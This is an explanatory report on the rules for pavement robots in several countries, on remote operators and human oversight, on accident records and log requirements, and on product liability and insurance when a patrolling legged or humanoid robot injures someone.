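| Japan, small vehicle | Whoever notifies the prefecture | Required, with full control | 6 km/h | Button that stops the motor at once | Not among the items to notify | Police can suspend operation |
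| Japan, trial permit | Trial organiser with a police permit | Required | Above 6 km/h only on suitable pavements | Emergency stop on the robot | Insurance or other means to pay | Stop, help the injured, suspend similar robots |
| South Korea | Operator of a certified robot | Operator must control the robot accurately | Up to 15 km/h, depending on weight | Part of certification | Compulsory | General law |
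| Virginia, USA | Company or agent that controls or monitors the device | Device can run with or without active control | 10 mph (16 km/h) | Brakes for a controlled stop | At least $100,000 | General law |
| Russia, July 2026 draft | Delivery firms in the experiment | No rule reported | 25 km/h on cycle paths, 10 km/h on pavements | No rule reported | No rule reported | Company and traffic police attend; company supplies video |
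| UK, 2026 plan | Undecided | Undecided | 4 mph (6.4 km/h) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

South Korea requires outdoor mobile robots to pass a safety certification before they can use pavements as pedestrians do. Its definition covers robots that move autonomously or by remote control for deliveries and similar tasks. It doesn't require wheels, so it may cover a legged robot, but the robot would still have to pass tests that suit wheeled machines better. Buyers should treat a legged robot's legal status as uncertain until the certifying body has accepted a comparable legged model.

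Virginia was the first American state to pass a law on personal delivery devices, and many others followed with similar definitions. Its law covers electric devices that operate on pavements and are "intended primarily to transport property". That could include a four-legged robot carrying parcels, but it does not include one on patrol, which carries nothing. The company operating the patrol robot would have to ask the city or the landowner for permission, since the state law gives it no right to use the pavement. Limits on weight and speed differ from state to state.

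Russia's rules apply to delivery robots, known there as rovers, within a legal experiment. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Доставка по регламенту* (2026) describes the draft that went to the government in July. A rover may be up to 110 cm long and 80 cm wide, and may weigh up to 120 kg. It must use cycle paths where they exist and give way to pedestrians. It may not use pavements less than a metre wide except to load or unload there, and it must avoid crossings where a traffic officer is on duty. It also needs a horn, so a robot that moves between Russia and Japan would need different warning settings.

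On 29 September, Izvestia's *Вкалывают роботы* (2026) reported that the government had set requirements for rovers, including giving way to others and letting emergency vehicles pass. The figures above come from the draft, so an operator needs to check them against the final text before relying on them. Spot would just fit the draft's length limit, but using it for patrols falls outside the scheme because a patrol isn't a delivery. It is unclear whether the scheme covers legged delivery robots.

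The UK transport ministry plans to consult on letting delivery robots use pavements at up to 4 mph, according to Geekweek Interia's *Z drogi śledzie, robot jedzie. Na chodnikach może się zrobić tłoczno*. Delivery robots already work in cities such as Leeds, Cambridge and Bristol, although their legal status is unclear. Starship Technologies, the largest operator, has made more than two million deliveries there since 2018. The charity Living Streets objects because of the risk to pedestrians, especially older and disabled people. Because the plan concerns delivery robots, it appears not to cover four-legged patrol robots. The consultation should settle whether delivery robots may have legs.

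The speed limits in the table are legal maximums, not safe speeds for a legged robot. At 6 km/h, a robot covers about 2.3 metres in the 1.4 seconds before a remote stop command takes effect. At Virginia's limit of 10 mph, it would cover 6.3 metres.

### Cities can still refuse

National or state permission may not be enough where a city has its own restrictions. As of June 2026, iDNES.cz reported the following positions on delivery robots:

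| City | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Toronto | No robots on pavements since 2021 |
| San Francisco | Limits in busy parts of the city |
| Chicago | Ban in two parts of the city |
| Glendale, California | Councillors considering a temporary ban |

Whether these restrictions also cover a legged patrol robot depends on how each by-law defines the device. Even if a company finds that its robot dog isn't a "delivery robot", it should get the city's answer in writing before going ahead, because a walking machine can also block a pavement.

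Glendale's mayor wants operating rules, compulsory insurance, limits in areas with many pedestrians, clear responsibility for operators and possibly permit fees. These measures would also suit legged robots if the city required someone to come and lift a fallen robot within a set time. In Chicago, the campaigner who wrote the petition against the robots said there had been reports of robots blocking emergency vehicles at crossings. Even though this account comes from a campaigner, it is a good reason to give the fire and ambulance services the operator's telephone number.

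### The EU's Machinery Regulation

EU machinery law governs how makers design and sell robots, but permission to use them on pavements is a national or local matter. Geekweek Interia, for example, describes delivery robots in Poland as operating in a legal grey area, with the owner or operator directly responsible for any damage.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It introduces requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. The definition doesn't require wheels, so it includes walking robots with an autonomous mode.

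Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and give a few commands from a distance. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. The system must also alert the supervisor to current or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and require intervention.

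The supervisor can use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the area of movement, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function isn't active.

The supervisor has to see the area of movement, so the control station should block the restart command while the picture is out of date. If a humanoid loses contact with its supervisor, it has to make a safe stop rather than cut its power.

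Full teleoperation goes beyond the supervisory function because the operator is driving the robot, for example by steering it through a crowd. The maker has to assess that mode separately. A buyer should ask for the risk assessment of both the autonomous and the remote-control modes, because a robot with a compliant autonomous mode may still have a poorly tested remote control.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

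The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. A walking robot doesn't become high-risk just by having legs or using AI. There are two main routes into the category:

| Route | Example for a walking robot | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a use on the act's list | A patrol robot that identifies people at a distance by their faces | 2 December 2027 |
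| AI is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, or is itself such a product | Learned software that performs a safety function | 2 August 2028 |

The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties to these dates. The list of uses also includes safety components in road traffic management, so it could cover a robot that directs cars. The entry on biometric identification doesn't make a patrol robot high-risk if the robot only detects that somebody is there, without identifying the person. Separate prohibitions apply to some police uses of live face recognition.

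The second route is harder to judge because machinery law and the AI Act overlap. The maker should state in writing which rules it applied to the robot's safety software, using the AI Act as amended by the Omnibus.

For a high-risk system, the provider has to design in human oversight, and the organisation using it has to assign competent people with the necessary training and authority. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard its output and use a stop control that brings it to a safe state. For biometric identification at a distance, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

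An operator who can press stop but has orders to keep interventions low wouldn't have real authority in this sense, and a guard who gets an alert about a suspect without the video it is based on wouldn't either. A company can follow these principles before the dates in the table, since they require little more than training and a better display.

### China's nine proposed standards

China has started a process that could lead to binding rules for humanoids. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) invited comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for nine mandatory national standards. These are projects to write standards, and none of the nine is in force.

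Xinhua names three of the nine planned standards, on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. The Russian news site 72news.ru, in *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), relays a report that the drafters have 18 months for each standard. Even if the ministry had approved all nine on the last day for comments, the drafts would not be due until about June 2028. The nine are separate from the six recommended standards that take effect in April 2027.

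Two requirements in the ethics proposal would affect remote operators. A humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on, and each machine would carry a unique, unalterable code to help trace it after an accident. The first requirement needs careful wording for teleoperation, because a bystander may hear that the machine is a robot while a human is speaking through it. Drafters could require the robot to indicate that as well.

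Since all three titles concern humanoids, those standards would not cover four-legged robots, but China's export controls may. Global Times reported that, from 29 December 2026, exporters will need a licence to ship certain legged robots abroad, along with specified joints, software and technologies. A company outside China should ask its supplier whether the controls cover its model and spare parts before it agrees to provide a city with a year of patrols.

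### Worked checklist: one Spot on patrol in Nagoya

Suppose the owner of an office building in Nagoya wants a Spot robot to patrol the surrounding pavement, with one remote operator and one attendant. It is unclear which vehicle class the robot belongs to, so the owner applies for a trial permit and starts with barriers in place, as in the 2024 Nagoya trial. The middle column of the table below gives the National Police Agency's criteria and conditions, and the right-hand column applies them to this patrol.

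| Matter | What the police require | What the owner prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A trial aimed at practical use, under the organiser's supervision | A written question, such as whether the robot notices open doors, and named people for each role |
| Vehicle status | Compliance with vehicle standards, or an exemption, if the robot is a vehicle | The transport ministry's answer in writing before the application |
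| Place and time | No serious obstruction, and reliable communication | A route at least 2.9 m wide, and a signal test along all of it at patrol hours |
| Earlier tests | Runs on a closed site under the conditions expected on the road | 240 hours of walking, including rain, darkness and a lost link |
| Operator | Training, including for emergencies, and a view and sound comparable to a pedestrian's | Microphones, a display of the picture's age, and a timed drill |
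| Stopping | An emergency stop on the robot, and a stop in a safe place if the link is slow or fails | A handset that makes Spot sit before it loses power, as well as the button on its body |
| Public notice | A sign that a trial is under way | The sign, a telephone number and the robot's ID |
| Help on site | Staff who can reach the robot quickly | The attendant, and a second person on call to lift it |
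| Compensation | Insurance or other means to pay for damage | A policy that names legged robots and remote operation |

The 2.9-metre width allows for a coned-off lane two metres wide and another 0.9 metres outside the cones for a wheelchair. Spot is about half a metre wide and 61 cm high, so it could topple about 61 cm to either side, and the lane leaves a little room to spare. If the pavement is narrower, the owner should choose another route.

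The police accept either 240 hours of running or suitable documents as proof that certain small vehicles are safe. The 240 hours aren't a specific requirement for quadrupeds, but they make a sensible target. A robot that runs for 90 minutes per battery charge would need 160 charges to reach it, which would take 40 days at six hours a day.

The application then goes through these steps:

1. The owner consults the local police station, with the robot's manual and a draft plan. If the manual rules out public places, the owner needs the maker's written agreement to the planned use first.
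2. The owner files the application. The police normally finish checking the papers within a week and attach conditions to the permit.
3. Before the robot walks autonomously or out of the operator's sight, police staff watch it on the road and check that it moves safely and that the operator can handle an emergency. They don't need this check if someone only steers it by hand within sight.
4. The attendant carries out the usual stop tests before each shift.
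5. After an accident, the operator stops the robot at once, and staff go to the scene, help anyone who is injured and make the road safe. The owner suspends the trial for this robot and any others that could have the same fault.
6. The permit lasts six months at most. Before it expires, the owner can take the results to the police and apply for a second stage without barriers.

The permit covers only a trial, so an owner who relies on it to sign a three-year patrol contract has no assurance that the robot will still be allowed on the pavement in the seventh month.

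## Records, reporting and liability after an accident

When a robot hurts someone, the operating company has to help that person and preserve the evidence of what happened. A robot that goes back on patrol may record over that evidence within hours.

### The first hour

The times below are proposed in addition to any accident duties in the robot's permit. The duty manager is the person in charge of the control room on that shift.

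| Time | Attendant | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | Stops the robot, and holds it steady before cutting the power if someone is underneath | The operator sends a stop command and locks the robot's movement |
| 1–5 minutes | Helps the injured person, calls an ambulance and keeps others back | The operator directs the ambulance to the right entrance |
| 5–15 minutes | Photographs the scene and asks witnesses for their names | The duty manager locks all recordings and blocks software updates |
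| 15–30 minutes | Stays with the robot | The duty manager informs the police, the permit authority, the landowner, the maker and the insurer |
| 30–60 minutes | Writes down what happened | The duty manager relieves the operator and suspends the affected function |

If the robot has no attendant, the operator calls an ambulance and sends someone to the site. Nobody should delay freeing a trapped person to save data. Cutting the power can erase data held only in the robot's working memory, so the robot should copy its log to permanent storage every few seconds.

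Staff should tell the police what the robot did and who was controlling it, but they shouldn't guess at the cause. The operator and the attendant should write their accounts separately, before they watch the video or talk to each other.

A suspension after an accident has to cover every robot that could have the same fault. For example, if a stop command took effect too late, the company should suspend remote operation of all robots that use the same software and network. If it can't identify the fault within an hour, it should take every robot of that model off the street. Someone who isn't responsible for the patrols' income should decide when patrols restart.

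### What the log must hold

| Entry | Minimum detail |
|---|---|
| Control mode | Autonomous, assisted or teleoperated, with the account in control and the time of each change |
| Commands | When the operator gave each one, when the robot received it and when its movement changed |
| Video | The frames the operator saw, each with the time of capture and the time of display |
| Latency | Video and command delays, at least once a second |
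| Alarms | Every alarm, whether anyone had muted it, and the response |
| Robot's state | Speed, posture, detected people and objects, and whether the obstacle stop was on |
| Software | Versions on the robot and at the control station, and who changed which setting |
| Workload | The other robots and requests the operator was handling at that moment |

The robot's own recording can't replace the video from the operator's screen, because the robot's recording is sharper and has no transmission delay. A reviewer may clearly see a child where the operator saw a few grey blocks two seconds later.

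Because the company has an interest in what the log shows, it should send a copy to an outside archive as soon as the duty manager locks the recordings. It should also send a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later edits the file, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one sent.

### One collision, three explanations

Suppose a quadruped is patrolling the courtyard of a housing estate at one metre per second. A resident steps out of a doorway three metres ahead and stands with her back to it. Three seconds later the robot knocks her down, and a tenth of a second after that it receives the operator's stop command. Each of these explanations accounts for the full 3.1 seconds:

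| Explanation | Video delay | Operator's reaction | Command delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late picture | 2.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Slow operator | 0.3 s | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Late command | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 2.1 s |

Investigators need to know when the control station displayed the first frame showing the resident, so that they can distinguish delayed video from a slow operator. They also need synchronised clocks to recognise a delayed command. In the last row, the operator pressed stop one second after the resident appeared. If the control station's clock was two seconds ahead of the robot's, the log would show the press at three seconds, the same as in the other two rows. Investigators then couldn't tell whether the operator or the connection was slow.

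A reasonable target is to keep the clocks within 0.02 seconds of each other and log the measured difference every minute.

Missing video causes a similar problem. Many recorders use a ring buffer, in which new recordings replace the oldest. Five cameras that each record 5 megabits per second produce 11.25 gigabytes an hour, so 32 gigabytes of storage hold a little under three hours. Two more 90-minute patrols would erase the footage of the collision. Investigators might still know when the robot stopped, but not whether a parked bicycle had hidden the resident from its cameras.

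### What an identity code can trace

In June 2026, Xinhua reported that a committee under China's industry ministry had launched a platform and a standard for tracking humanoids from production to recycling. Each robot gets a permanent 29-character code. The platform had by then assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. According to Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, the code consists of two characters for the country, four for the maker, six for the model and 17 for the individual machine.

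The standard requires anyone who sells or uses a humanoid in China to have the robot on file. A repairer who replaces a key part must have authorisation, link the part to the robot's code and retest the robot. After a fall, investigators could use these records to check whether someone had recently replaced a knee joint and which other robots have the same part.

The code identifies the robot but can't show who was controlling it, whether it was in autonomous mode, what the operator saw or when a command arrived. Biometric Update, citing a LinkedIn article, reports that the platform also collects maintenance logs and live data on joint wear and battery condition. Even if that is correct, those records would be more useful for investigating a mechanical failure than for finding out why a robot stopped too late. The committee's chair, Xie Shaofeng, told Xinhua that without real-time, trustworthy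 data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defective product.

The scheme covers only humanoids, so the quadruped in the courtyard would have no such code. The standard requires owners to delete all stored data before recycling a robot, so a company with an open claim should copy the accident data first.

### Routes to compensation

An injured person can often claim on several grounds at once. For a negligence claim, they have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their injury. An operator who was watching a film would have breached that duty. An operator who responded within a second of seeing the danger probably met it, even if the video feed was two seconds behind.

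In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. This matters because few remote operators could afford to compensate someone for a serious injury. If a contractor employs the operator, it is less certain who is liable, and courts often look at who directed the work. The company running the robots can also be negligent itself, for instance if it assigned too many robots to one operator or skipped the stop tests.

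Event organisers and landlords are liable mainly for what they control, such as barriers, opening hours and access to the site. A landlord who ignores residents' reports of near misses may share liability even if they never operated the robot.

Someone harmed by a robot can bring a product liability claim against its maker or others in the supply chain. They generally have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the robot injures a pet, most legal systems treat this as damage to the owner's property, so the owner can usually claim the vet's bill but nothing for the animal's suffering.

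### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026. The old rules still apply to robots sold before the change, no matter when the accident happens. A company that leases a robot should therefore get written proof of when that particular machine was first placed on the EU market.

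Under the directive, software is a product. A digital service also counts as a component if the robot can't perform one of its functions without it. This probably covers a maker's cloud service that carries stop commands. If the maker is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative.

The operating company isn't normally liable under these rules, although it can be liable for negligence. It takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies the robot without the maker's consent and then puts it into service. A security firm could easily become liable this way by installing its own walking software.

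Claimants used to have great difficulty proving what had gone wrong inside a complex machine. Now, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form. Courts must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
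- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Courts must also presume a defect, or its link with the injury, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is unclear how much it helps a claimant when the robot has already overwritten its video. The presumption for breaking mandatory rules doesn't apply to voluntary standards, such as those now available for humanoids.

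Makers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for behaviour that a robot learned in simulation. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A maker can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

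The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm. To claim under the directive, the woman frightened by a humanoid in Macau would have needed a diagnosis and would have had to show that the robot was defective.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear. Seven days may be long enough for routine patrol video, but the company should keep an accident file for at least ten years.

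Each member state must write these rules into its own law, and some are late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft. Sweden's new law was due to start on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so these delays could affect claims for accidents soon after the change.

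Germany goes further than the directive by also letting courts order third parties to disclose records, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. If a resident sues only the maker, the court could order the security company to hand over its control-station log. Third parties may withhold trade secrets, and their refusing to disclose records doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective.

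The UK hasn't changed its rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, has proposed treating software as a product and is consulting until 14 January 2027.

### How American and Chinese law differ

| Question | EU, new rules | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | EU and member states | Mostly the individual states | National Civil Code |
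| Is software by itself a product? | Yes | Courts disagree | Unsettled |
| How does a claimant get the logs? | Court order, once the claim is plausible | Broad exchange of evidence before trial | Court order; a refusal can count against the holder |
| What if someone else was also at fault? | A liable maker still owes the injured person the full amount | Many states divide the payment by share of fault | Depends on how the faults combined |
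| Can a court punish the maker with extra damages? | Not under the directive | Often, for reckless conduct | Yes, if it knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone |

In the United States, a claimant's lawyers can usually demand logs, emails and test reports before trial and question the operator under oath. This makes it easier to find out, for example, that a manager had muted an alarm. But a company that carelessly loses a recording may escape the harshest penalty, because a judge in federal court can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it.

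Under China's Civil Code, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from either the maker or the seller, who then settle the cost between themselves. Employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, but can recover money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The code also requires venues and event organisers to protect people's safety. If an outside firm's robot kicks a visitor, a venue that failed in this duty may have to pay what the firm can't.

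It is uncertain how courts will apply these rules to robots. Professor Zhao Ming of Capital University of Economics and Business said in a January 2026 article on Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, that a fall could result from a design defect, a software error or poor handling, and that Chinese law had no specific precedents for distinguishing between these causes.

### What insurers offer

China's large property insurers began selling specialised robot policies in September 2025, according to Yicai's *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*. The state-owned insurer PICC covers damage to the robot, including from falls and cyberattacks, and injuries to other people (EHangzhou, *Insurance policy for humanoid robots*, 2025). PICC's Suzhou branch issued a liability policy, focused on delivery robots, that pays up to 1 million yuan (zhangxinyue, on the business site TMTPost, 2025),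 though a lifelong disability could easily cost more.

Insurers also cover leased robots. In January 2026 Ping An issued a policy that combines a lease with cover for injuries to others, product quality and data leaks. Anue reported that one rental platform requires insurance for every robot. CPIC sells cover by the day, week or month, which suits a single show.

Outside China, the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine announced a policy for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, on sale from November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, the policy covers injuries to third parties and the wages of replacement workers, and costs about 20 per cent more than insurance for conventional industrial equipment. A British policy described in Blu Radio's *Lanzan seguro para robots domésticos que cubre daños en casa* covers only household humanoids, but it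 pays for someone to recover or safely disable a malfunctioning robot, which would be just as useful on a street.

Buyers should check whether "robot insurance" covers injuries at all. Beijing insurers formed an alliance in September 2026, but its first product pays for repairs after the maker's warranty ends, according to Báo Mới's *Robot phát triển nhanh, thị trường bảo hiểm đón làn sóng mới*. A company running street patrols should also ask whether the policy covers contractors, operators abroad, delayed commands and software the company has modified.

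Insurers set prices partly by guesswork. (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) describes underwriters who have few past losses to learn from and can't easily tell who was at fault. Asia Insurance Review's *China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance* (2026) reports that the association has announced model clauses for humanoids.

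Experience with cars suggests that access to data will matter as much as the wording of the insurance policy. In an article republished by China National Radio, Long Ge, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhongtuobang, said that carmakers keep accident data to themselves, so an insurer that has paid a victim can't recover the money from the maker. He said the association's new model terms for connected electric cars should change that. A company that leases a robot can likewise require in its contract that the maker release the complete log within a few days of an accident.

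### The courtyard collision, party by party

Suppose the collision happened in Germany in March 2027 and involved a robot that came onto the market that January. A security company leased the robot from a rental firm, and the manufacturer is outside the EU. The log supports the first of the three explanations, that the image arrived late.

| Party | Record | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Pressed stop 0.9 s after the resident appeared on the screen | The operator was attentive and reacted quickly |
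| Security company | A manager had muted the alarm for old pictures, and the robot walked on for 40 s with video two seconds late | The company had disabled a safeguard |
| Maker | The obstacle stop was on but detected nobody | The robot failed to notice a person standing in plain view |
| Maker | Its software update went onto the robot four days earlier | The maker controlled the software and can't blame later changes |
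| Rental firm | All cameras passed a test when it delivered the robot | It probably did not supply a damaged machine |
| Landlord | Two residents had reported near misses at the same doorway | It knew of the danger |
| Mobile carrier | The upload rate collapsed before the accident | The network caused the delay, but not that the carrier broke its contract |

With a normal video delay of 0.3 seconds, the robot would have received the command after 1.3 seconds. If it needed 0.3 metres to halt, it would have stopped 1.4 metres short of the resident. The late video and the failed obstacle stop were therefore both causes of the collision, because either timely video or a working obstacle stop could have prevented it.

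The resident can claim from the maker or the importer for the defect, and from the security company for negligence. A robot walking into someone who is standing still looks like an obvious malfunction, so there is a good chance that a court will presume a defect. The maker can't reduce what it owes her by pointing to the muted alarm, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the security company afterwards. The landlord's liability depends on whether it passed on the residents' reports.

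If the records showed that someone at the security company had switched off the obstacle stop, the claim against the company would be much stronger. The maker would still have to explain why its robot could walk at full speed among residents with that function off.

### Does the operator take the blame for the design?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

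In the best-known precedent, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

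The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The case supports Elish's argument only in part, because the driver could have put the phone away. But Uber had asked one person to watch a car that rarely needed help, a job in which attention predictably declines. The criminal case dealt only with the driver's role.

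Robot operators can end up in the same position. After the kick in Xiangyang, the museum blamed the trainee operator, although it had put up no barrier. In the courtyard case, a company without a record of the operator's screen could show the robot's clear, undelayed video and ask why the operator waited three seconds.

It is worth recording who is in control of a robot, because a named person may take more care. Operators who know they'll have to account for their actions have a reason to stay off the phone and report poor video. If responsibility is spread across a maker, a contractor and a control room, each may assume that another is watching. But the threat of blame can't help an operator see a resident who hasn't yet appeared on the screen.

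Each person's responsibility should match what they could have changed. The operator can be responsible for paying attention and for stopping the robot when in doubt. A named manager should be responsible for staffing, alarm settings and the decision to send the robot out, and needs the authority to cancel a patrol. After an accident, the company should give the operator a copy of the log and pay for independent legal advice, because its own lawyers may have a strong reason to argue that the operator reacted too slowly.
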